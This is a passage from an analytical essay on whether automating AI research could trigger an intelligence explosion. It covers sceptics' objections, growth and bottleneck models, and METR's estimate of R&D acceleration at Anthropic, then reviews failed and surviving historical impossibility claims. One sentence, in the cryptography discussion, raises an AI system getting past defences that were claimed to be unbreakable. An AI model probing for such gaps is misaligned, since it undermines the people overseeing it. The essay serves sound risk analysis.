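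An intelligence explosion also requires the gains in ability to stay large. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and its successors add 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 120. Most of the case against Good is about whether the gains will stay large.

### Chollet's and Thorstad's objections

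François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, attacked the argument in a 2017 essay. Aaronson complained about it under the title "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", but the Lifeboat Foundation's repost is called *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, a milder title that suits most of the essay better.

The part of this claim that sounds most like a proof of impossibility uses the no-free-lunch theorem. Chollet takes the theorem to show that general intelligence doesn't exist, only intelligence suited to particular problems. Aaronson objects that the theorem is a trivial statement about random problems, and real problems aren't random. Even if Chollet were right, that wouldn't do much to rule out rapid self-improvement, since a system that was brilliant only at AI research could still speed up AI research.

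Chollet's main argument, as quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, is that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence." Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities, and most people with very high IQs lead ordinary lives. On this view, people are clever mainly because of the language, tools and institutions they inherit, so a better brain alone wouldn't achieve much. Chollet adds that science already improves its own tools, yet advances at a roughly steady pace while using exponentially more resources.

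Chollet mocked the idea that intelligence gives its owners almost supernatural power over their environment. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this is a good description of a human as seen by a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees live on the same planet as people, so the environment can't explain the whole difference. Chollet could answer that people needed many thousands of years to build their civilisation. But an AI system doesn't have to start from nothing, because it learns from what people have written and can use their tools. It might still lack chips and time for experiments, so the objection becomes one about bottlenecks.

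The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful claim in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), arguing that the hypothesis "rests on undersupported growth assumptions". Chalmers, for instance, defended it by assuming that more intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. Thorstad wants evidence that this holds over many rounds of self-improvement, and gives reasons to doubt it. Good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical limits end every period of exponential growth. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains, for example in chess ratings.

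| Objection | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| No intelligence is general (Chollet) | In-principle argument with a false linking premise |
| The environment limits what a better brain can do (Chollet) | Engineering bet |
| Science improves its own tools without exploding (Chollet) | Engineering bet, based on past cases |
| Good ideas get harder to find (Thorstad) | Engineering bet |
| One slow step can hold up the rest (Thorstad) | Engineering bet |
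| Physics limits growth (Thorstad) | In-principle argument, but the limit may be far away |

Overall, Thorstad concludes that proponents of an intelligence explosion haven't made their case, which is a weaker claim than a forecast that no explosion will happen. The strength of his objection therefore depends on how much evidence has come in since he wrote.

### A simple growth model

Economists have a standard way to set diminishing returns against a growing workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use this version:

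dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, better software increases E in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises as A grows if λ is larger than β.

The ratio λ/β is called r. If research effort doubles, software quality can double r times before progress slows to its old pace. Progress therefore speeds up when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

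In the two model runs below, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace. The first run uses Chan and colleagues' averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The second uses λ = 0.7 and β = 1.

| Doubling of software quality | r ≈ 1.4 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 5.5 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 6.8 months |
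| Fourth | 2.0 months | 8.4 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 10.3 months |
| First nine together | 17 months | about 9 years |

After nine doublings, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start in the first run, and less than a sixth as fast in the second.

Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but that doesn't settle whether r is below 1. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over those four decades, research effort doubled a little over four times and chip density doubled about 20 times. Density therefore doubled nearly five times for each doubling of effort, which makes r nearly 5. Chip density didn't grow explosively because people did the research, and their number didn't grow with chip density.

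For AI software, Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values of r for three subfields run from 1.2 to 1.9. But two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, and one goes down to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort crudely, by counting people who had published in each subfield. Computing power also grew quickly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r.

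The value of λ, 1.40, is also suspicious. It implies that twice as many researchers would get 2.6 times as much done, but in practice researchers often duplicate each other's work. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged, but progress would then take 32 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast. Even a reliable value of r would therefore not be enough to predict how sudden an explosion would be.

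Taken literally, the first run also produces infinitely many doublings in about 19 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. Training runs can last three months or more, and the fifth doubling already takes half as long as some of them, so developers would have to make many of the gains by improving existing models.

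### When experiments need chips

The model above leaves out computing power. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to test it, and testing takes chips. If the number of AI researchers grows a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same, many of the researchers may have to wait to run their tests.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. More exactly, it is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Taxis and taxi drivers have a low elasticity, since a firm with ten cars gains little from a hundredth driver, while two brands of petrol have a high one. Economists call inputs complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

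A standard formula for research output R, which gives labour L and computing power K equal weight, is

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where σ is the elasticity. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes R = √(LK).) With K fixed, extra labour multiplies output as follows:

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
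| Unlimited | 2 | no limit | no limit |

In the first column, even infinitely many brilliant researchers could only double output.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They found that computing power and labour were substitutes in the basic version of their model, but complements in a version that accounts for the size of leading models.

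The disagreement is about how large a useful experiment has to be. Suppose a company sets aside enough computing power for ten full-size training runs. If small experiments show what works in large models, it can run thousands of them. If each experiment has to be a tenth the size of a full run, it can run only 100, however many ideas its AI researchers have. More efficient algorithms wouldn't raise that number, because they would improve the full-size runs just as much. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, but other methods help only at large scale. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, which seems right.

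Besides chips, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers data and human labour as possible bottlenecks, which could hold up research if AI can do only some of the work. If people have to do 10% of the work and can't do it any faster, making the other 90% instantaneous speeds up the whole only tenfold. If they have to do 1%, the limit is a hundredfold. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how quickly the human share shrinks. A model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats this as a quantity to measure, the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks falls when technology improves by 1%.

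### Anthropic's research in 2026

To look for acceleration inside a company, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

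Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

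Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on the sceptics' case, but METR could not publish the details about bottlenecks. Public models alone are weaker evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at those models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace.

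The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on that model's documentation, reports that Anthropic credited the jump to advances by human researchers. It also notes that a model's score on such an index reflects the work that went into building the model, not what the model will contribute to its successors.

Anthropic's own statements have changed quickly. Its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the reason. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the same document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk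 Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company had already met it, based on the policy and METR's findings. The policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic only expects, so meeting the threshold wouldn't by itself show that AI has already doubled the pace.

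### What a doubling implies

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, and compute hasn't been growing any faster, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra settles on about ten times.

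Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which is close. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

Both sides can use Cotra's estimate. It suggests that AI researchers are already very useful, but also that making people ten times as fast only doubles progress, the kind of loss Thorstad's bottlenecks would produce. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that the doubling rules out strong versions of the bottleneck view, in which extra labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. He thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, and that an intelligence explosion "could go either way".

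That is a fair reading if METR is right about the cause. But a doubling at one moment is weak evidence for choosing between the columns of the elasticity table, because they diverge only as labour keeps growing. With σ = 1, four times as much labour doubles research output, while with σ a little above 0.5, doubling it takes far more labour.

### *AI as Normal Technology*

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even if AI improves very fast in the laboratory, the rest of the world may not change as fast. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption by people and organisations. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them.

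Real-world testing also takes time, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that the software company Epic made to warn hospitals of sepsis. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. More computing power could not have replaced testing the tool in a hospital.

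Chan and colleagues accept part of this, although they take an intelligence explosion seriously. They write that even AI systems that outdo people in general may not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. But these delays can slow protection more than harm. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

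AI research is unusually well suited to automation, because many of its experiments run on computers and produce a score. Judgement may be harder to automate. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is difficult to apply to tasks whose success takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. In METR's latest tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that they fall short on open-ended tasks.

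Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a bet based on the history of other technologies, and it looks like a good one for medicine, construction or government. It is a weaker bet where users don't have to wait for anyone else. AI companies can adopt their own models at once. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development work done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Attackers don't need institutional approval either. Slow adoption can even increase the danger if the organisations that need to defend themselves are the slowest to change.

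### Measurements that would decide it

The sceptics' remaining objections are bets about measurable quantities. A low r would not mean slow progress over the next few years. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress didn't keep accelerating.

The most useful evidence would be an estimate of r with computing power held fixed. A company could give research teams the same chips but very different amounts of AI labour and compare how much their algorithms improve. It could also record how it divides its spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, since Chan and colleagues say this information is needed to estimate r. If r were clearly below 1 across pretraining and later training, a lasting software explosion would be very unlikely.

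Finding out whether chips are the bottleneck requires knowing how well small experiments predict results in the largest models, and whether that changes as models improve. A second test is to track whether progress speeds up as research labour increases. On Cotra's assumptions, a further fourfold increase in researchers' speed should roughly double the rate at which algorithms improve, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. If the rate barely changed, the bottleneck would be real.

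How much of the work still needs people also matters, but lines of code are a poor measure of it, because AI can write nearly all the code while people still make the few decisions that the rest of the work depends on. A better measure is how much longer a project takes because it has to wait for a person, and whether that delay shrinks with each generation of models.

Most of this information exists only inside AI companies, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring the companies to report it. METR listed estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the evidence it had seen at Anthropic but could not publish.

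## How past claims of impossibility have fared

Many of the arguments described so far are too recent for anyone to know how they will turn out. Older claims of impossibility, including three about AI from the 1960s and 1970s, have had longer to succeed or fail. When a claim has failed, it helps to know which part of the argument went wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) distinguishes an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer starts with a theory of gravity, builds a model by deciding which bodies to include and where they are, and then does the calculations. The model's assumptions act as a linking premise.

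### Claims that held

In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine proposals for squaring the circle or for perpetual motion machines. Nobody had yet proved either impossible, so the Academy was betting on a long record of failed attempts, and it turned out to be right about both.

Squaring the circle means using a straightedge and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so the square needs sides of length √π. Starting from a length of 1, you can construct only lengths that can be calculated by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Every such length solves some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, as √2 solves x² − 2 = 0. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π solves no such equation, so √π doesn't either, and the square cannot be constructed.

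A perpetual motion machine would break the conservation of energy, which physicists established in the 1840s. This law rests on experiments, so it is less certain than Lindemann's theorem. But it applies to every design, so an inventor can't escape it by rearranging the wheels, weights and magnets. Turing's result about halting has also held. Better checkers handle more programs but never all of them.

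Each of these three claims concerns an exactly defined goal and depends on facts that no builder can change. That exactness also makes the claims narrow. For example, someone who uses 355/113 in place of π can construct a square whose area differs from the circle's by less than one part in ten million, which is accurate enough for carpentry.

### Von Neumann and hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists suspected that particles have further properties, called hidden variables, that determine each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published what many physicists took to be a proof that such variables were impossible.

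The proof assumes that for any two quantities R and S,

Exp(R + S) = Exp(R) + Exp(S)

where Exp is the average result of many measurements. Ordinary quantum states obey this rule even when no experiment can measure R and S together. Von Neumann assumed that particles with the same hidden variables would obey it too.

Measuring a particle's spin along the x direction always gives +1 or −1 in suitable units, and so does measuring it along the y direction. Measuring the sum of the two requires a separate experiment, with the magnet in a third position, and always gives +√2 or −√2. If hidden variables fix every result, the average for particles with the same hidden variables is that fixed result. The rule that averages add would then require two numbers, each +1 or −1, to add up to +√2 or −√2. They can only add up to −2, 0 or 2, so hidden variables seem impossible.

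Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, objected that the rule only has to hold after one averages over the hidden variables. Suppose 1,000 particles all have spin +1 along x, and that hidden variables fix their other results like this:

| Quantity | Fixed results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Spin along x | +1 for all 1,000 | 1 |
| Spin along y | +1 for 500, −1 for 500 | 0 |
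| Sum of the two | +√2 for 854, −√2 for 146 | about 1 |

The averages add up as quantum mechanics requires, although the results for a single particle never do. Bell gave a general scheme like this for spin and explained that there is no reason to expect the results of three different experiments to add up.

The philosopher Grete Hermann had made the same objection in 1935. *Homer nodded* (Mermin and Schack, 2018) quotes her remark that von Neumann's proof "stands or falls with this assumption". She also asked why undiscovered laws should have the same mathematical form as known ones. *Grete Hermann* (2008) recounts that people still cited the proof widely. David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory in 1952, yet two physicists wrote in 1963 that von Neumann had given a "rather decisive answer". Bell didn't know about Hermann's work when he raised the objection again.

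Some philosophers think Hermann and Bell misread the proof. In *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (2010), Bub argues that von Neumann excluded only theories whose basic properties match the quantities of quantum mechanics in a particular way, and that Bohm's theory is not one of them. In one of Bohm's examples, a particle sits at rest in a box, but measuring its momentum gives a nonzero value because the measurement sets it moving. Bub treats the rule about averages as defining "R + S" when R and S can't be measured together, so it can't be false. Mermin and Schack reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines the sum, which makes the rule a claim that could be false. In *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018), Dennis Dieks argues that von Neumann never claimed to have ruled out hidden variables altogether.

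Von Neumann wrote that quantum mechanics would have to be "objectively false" for any hidden-variable theory to work, which makes Dieks's reading hard to accept without qualification. Both sides accept the calculation and agree that it leaves room for Bohm's theory. The impossibility claim failed because it relied on the premise that hidden variables must obey a rule that only the averages need to obey. Bell's theorem of 1964 makes a narrower claim, which has fared much better. It rules out hidden-variable theories in which distant systems can't influence each other instantly, and experiments have supported it. Bohm's theory survives because it allows such influences.

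### The Coleman-Mandula theorem

Physicists distinguish two kinds of symmetry. External symmetries concern space and time. For example, the laws of physics stay the same if one moves or rotates an experiment. Internal symmetries concern kinds of particle. For example, the strong nuclear force acts the same way on protons and neutrons. In the 1960s physicists hoped to combine the two kinds of symmetry in a single structure in which they would affect each other. This might have explained why neutrons are slightly heavier than protons.

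In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under five conditions, spacetime and internal symmetries can coexist only if neither affects the other. They called one condition "both technical and ugly" and hoped that others would weaken or remove it. According to Dardashti, the theorem ended much of the discussion about combining the two kinds of symmetry.

The way around it didn't involve any of the five conditions. Coleman and Mandula had also assumed, without saying so, that symmetries form a Lie algebra. In a Lie algebra, one combines two operations A and B by taking the difference between doing them in one order and in the other:

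[A, B] = AB − BA

A graded Lie algebra also allows some pairs to combine as a sum:

{A, B} = AB + BA

Between 1971 and 1974, three groups of physicists used this more general structure to build supersymmetry, which does combine internal and external symmetries. None of them had set out to evade the theorem, and their first papers didn't mention it. Mathematicians had introduced graded Lie algebras in the mid-1950s, so the mathematics needed to get around the theorem had already been published when Coleman and Mandula proved it.

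As with von Neumann, the calculation was right but an assumption was too narrow. The theorem was still useful. In 1975 Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius extended it to graded Lie algebras and found that supersymmetry was essentially the only exception. So far supersymmetry is only a mathematical possibility, since experiments haven't found the particles it predicts.

### Kelvin's age of the Earth

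In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Earth was probably about 98 million years old, which would have ruled out the much longer history many geologists believed in.

He assumed that the Earth began as a hot solid ball and had been cooling by conduction ever since. The ground gets warmer as one digs down, and the theory of heat conduction implies that this increase becomes gentler over time:

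G = T₀ / √(πκt)

Here G is the rise in temperature per metre of depth, T₀ is the starting temperature, t is the time since then and κ measures how easily heat spreads through rock. Solving for the age gives

t = T₀² / (πκG²)

Kelvin estimated the Earth's age by calculating how long it had been cooling. An initial temperature of 3,900 °C, a temperature gradient of 0.0365 °C per metre near the surface and a thermal diffusivity of 37 square metres a year give an age of about 98 million years. Because the data were uncertain, Kelvin at first allowed anything from 20 to 400 million years, and he later settled on 20 to 40 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

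Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was too low mainly because he assumed that the inside of the Earth doesn't move. Hot rock deep underground flows slowly and carries heat upwards, which keeps the outer layers warm for much longer than conduction could. Kelvin's former assistant John Perry argued in 1895 that if heat travelled more easily in the interior, the Earth could be billions of years old. Kelvin also left out radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside and wasn't discovered until 1896. This is the usual explanation for his error, but the geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter showed in 2007 that including radioactivity would have changed his answer very little.

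The theory of conduction was sound and the arithmetic was correct, but the model was wrong. Perry found its weak assumption a year before the discovery of radioactivity, without any new physics.

### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel began working on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1951, and a year later he was probably the only person in the world working on it more than half-time. By the end of the decade he had become the field's best-known critic. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he claimed to have an "almost full-fledged demonstration" that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

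Bar-Hillel set out the argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. His example was a short passage in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Readers know at once that it is an enclosure here, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out, since the sizes of pens and toy boxes are not in the text or the dictionary.

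Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the computer this knowledge. He replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical", because people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. But people infer such facts instead of storing them, and Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might do the same. He objected that nobody had a serious proposal for how to make it do so. By this stage his argument had become a bet on how research would go rather than a claim about what one can imagine a program doing.

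Bar-Hillel also made narrower claims. In the main survey, he wrote that he didn't believe a machine that couldn't learn would ever translate consistently well, a limit that applies only to machines of that design. Bar-Hillel (1953) had even said that success would take storage for trillions of bits, programs that learn, or some combination of the two. But Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, called speculation about using learning machines for translation premature at best.

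Modern systems have both of the things Bar-Hillel listed in 1953. A neural network with 200 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 3.2 trillion bits, and training sets the weights. Language models now correctly translate his example sentence, "The box was in the pen." They may have learned the answer from discussions of Bar-Hillel, but they also handle new sentences of the same kind.

Bar-Hillel's standard for high quality was the work of an average qualified translator. The subtitle of *REBEAL* (2026) is "Human References Are No Longer the Best Translation, and Metrics Do Not Notice", where references are the human translations that evaluators compare machine output with. Its data include translations from English to German and from Chinese to English, so it is poor evidence about languages with little written text. The main annual evaluation of machine translation covered 30 language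 pairs in 2025. In the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues call for an end to "Easy Test Sets".

Part of Bar-Hillel's argument was right. Macklovitch (1995) reads it as showing that a translator needs knowledge from outside the text and the ability to reason about it. Bar-Hillel also warned that a smooth machine translation can hide serious errors from its readers, and that warning still applies. He was wrong to assume that a computer could get this outside knowledge only if people found a way to write it all down. Good automatic translation took about half a century to arrive, so his forecast that it would not come in the foreseeable future was much better than his claim that it never would.

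### Minsky and Papert on perceptrons

A perceptron is an early kind of neural network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. In the simple version that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, each unit takes some of the points in an image as input and outputs 1 or 0. The perceptron multiplies these outputs by weights, adds them up and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold.

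Suppose an image has only two points, each black or white, and the perceptron should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is black. If each unit looks at one point and outputs 1 when it is black, the weights w₁ and w₂ have to satisfy four conditions:

- With no black points the answer is "no", so 0 ≤ θ.
- With only the first point black it is "yes", so w₁ > θ.
- With only the second point black it is "yes", so w₂ > θ.
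- With both points black it is "no", so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

The second and third conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights satisfies all four.

Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can determine whether the number of black points among n is odd only if at least one of its units takes input from all n points. The proof averages the perceptron's weighted sum over every rearrangement of the points. If each unit takes input from at most k points, this average is a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of black points. It has to cross the threshold each time that number rises by one, which makes n crossings, and a polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times. So k must be at least n. They also proved that if each unit takes input from only a limited number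 of points, a perceptron can't determine whether a figure is all in one piece when the image is large enough.

These theorems are still true, but adding a second layer of units solves the two-point problem. One unit, h, is 1 if both points are black and 0 otherwise, and the network answers "yes" if the number of black points minus 2h is greater than ½. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with several layers could represent such functions, but nobody had a good way to train them. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called testing that judgment an important research problem.

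In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error, could train networks with several layers, including on small versions of the odd-or-even problem. Minsky and Papert remained sceptical in the expanded 1988 edition of their book, because success on small problems didn't show that the method would work on large ones. This was a reasonable worry, and gradient-based training still can't efficiently solve some large versions, such as the 100-bit problem described earlier. But the method turned out to scale very well for images, speech and text.

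In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved limits on single-layer neural networks. They also guessed that networks with many layers would be similarly limited, and they labelled this as a guess, but it turned out to be wrong. Readers who took the book as proof that neural networks were hopeless were claiming more than Minsky and Papert had.

### Dreyfus on rules and skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized AI in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. His main target was symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules and a program reasons with them.

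Dreyfus argued that human skill doesn't consist of following rules. Learner drivers may follow a rule about when to change gear, but experienced drivers respond to the situation without consulting one. Rules also need interpretation. A rule about keeping your distance from the car in front has exceptions, such as traffic jams, and any list of exceptions has exceptions of its own. If people needed a further rule to apply each rule, they could never act. Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem because their bodies, needs and upbringing give them a sense of what matters.

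This argument has held up well as a criticism of symbolic AI. Researchers spent decades writing down common-sense knowledge, but the resulting programs still failed in situations nobody had anticipated. The systems that could eventually recognise faces and hold conversations learned to do so from examples.

Dreyfus's argument fails when used to predict what machines can achieve. He had pointed out how badly computers played chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to the program Mac Hack. Thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with rules that people had largely written. Dreyfus may have been right that grandmasters don't play this way, but a machine doesn't have to play like them to beat them.

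The argument also doesn't apply to every program. A neural network runs on an ordinary computer, which follows rules for arithmetic, but those aren't rules for recognising a face. Dreyfus recognised this distinction, remarking that planets don't solve equations as they go round the sun. In a 1992 edition of the book he took neural networks more seriously, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared much of our brain structure, needs and experience. Language models have no bodies or childhoods, yet they can discuss almost any subject. His doubts are more plausible for robots, which must deal directly with the physical world.

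Dreyfus's theory of human skill has held up better than his premise that machines would have to become skilled in the same way.

### Assumptions that people can drop

None of these six claims failed because of a mistake in calculation, though such mistakes are common. Ord and colleagues cite a study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* which found that roughly 11% of the statistical results were flawed, largely because of rounding and copying errors. But many people check a famous argument, and they can find a wrong step more easily than an unstated assumption.

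An exact goal wasn't enough to make a claim last either, since Coleman and Mandula defined theirs about as precisely as Lindemann did. Lindemann's claim lasted because his assumptions about the tools are part of what squaring the circle means, so anyone who drops them is solving another problem. But a physicist can drop von Neumann's rule about individual particles and still have a hidden-variable theory. An engineer can add a layer to a perceptron, or let a translation program learn from text, and still have what the critics said was impossible.

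Cryptographers often find that a proof's assumptions fail in practice, because attackers deliberately look for assumptions to break. *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?* gives the example of a method for exchanging secret keys that Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed in 1984. The laws of quantum mechanics were supposed to make it unbreakable. But some light sources that should send one photon at a time occasionally send several, which allows an attack that the proof did not cover. Anyone who claims that an AI system could never get past some defence has to anticipate everything the system might try.

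### Why these cases give no failure rate

We can't use famous cases to estimate how often claims of impossibility fail, because failures make better stories and so get retold more often. Suppose people have made 1,000 such claims and 50 were wrong. If writers retell one in five of the wrong claims and one in 500 of the right ones, readers will hear about ten failures and two successes. They might conclude that over 80% of such claims fail, when the true figure is 5%.

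Dardashti lists several theorems in physics that people found ways around. One seemed to show that computers can't simulate neutrinos on a grid of points, until physicists gave the grid an extra dimension. Dardashti notes that one could infer from this history that people will get around current theorems too. The list shows that this is possible, but it leaves out the theorems that nobody has got around. People also rarely report that an impossibility claim still holds, such as the claim that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine.

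Some stories about past claims of impossibility may not be true. Kelvin is widely reported to have said that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible, but Lipton mentions evidence that he never said it.

The record can also make claims of impossibility look more reliable than they are. If people believe a false claim, they may stop looking for a way around it, and the claim will seem to hold. Hermann's objection had little effect for three decades, and without Bohm and Bell, von Neumann's proof might have kept its reputation even longer.

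A fair estimate of how often impossibility claims fail would need a list of claims compiled before their outcomes were known. Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate roughly how often scientific arguments contain serious flaws. They cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They treat this as a minimum, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Even perfect scrutiny would miss a case like the Coleman-Mandula theorem, because the theorem is correct but was wrongly thought to rule out every way of combining spacetime and internal symmetries.

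## How past bets on engineering difficulty have fared

An engineering bet with a deadline is settled by that deadline, while a claim of impossibility can stay unsettled for centuries. Doubters have lost some famous engineering bets and won others that people remember less well. Where they lost, the difficulty they pointed to was often real. Sometimes engineers solved it, overcoming the difficulty as the doubters had described it, and sometimes they bypassed it, reaching the goal by a method that avoided it.

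### Newcomb and the aeroplane

In his 1901 magazine article *Is the Airship Coming*, the astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that the answer depended first of all on new scientific discoveries. He expected the first successful flyer to carry "nothing heavier than an insect" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Down to Earth*, 2009). The Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane carried Orville Wright on 17 December 1903.

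Newcomb had given his reasons two months earlier, in an essay he later included in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. He argued that a bird is a complete flying machine, but an aeroplane has to carry a pilot, whose 150 pounds of dead weight might be an insurmountable obstacle. He also thought engines were crude compared with muscles. And since an aeroplane stays up only while it moves fast, he couldn't see how the pilot would ever stop.

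A newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, reports a further argument, which Newcomb based on a "law of nature". If a builder enlarges a machine without changing its design, its weight grows with the cube of its length. Wing area grows only with the square, and

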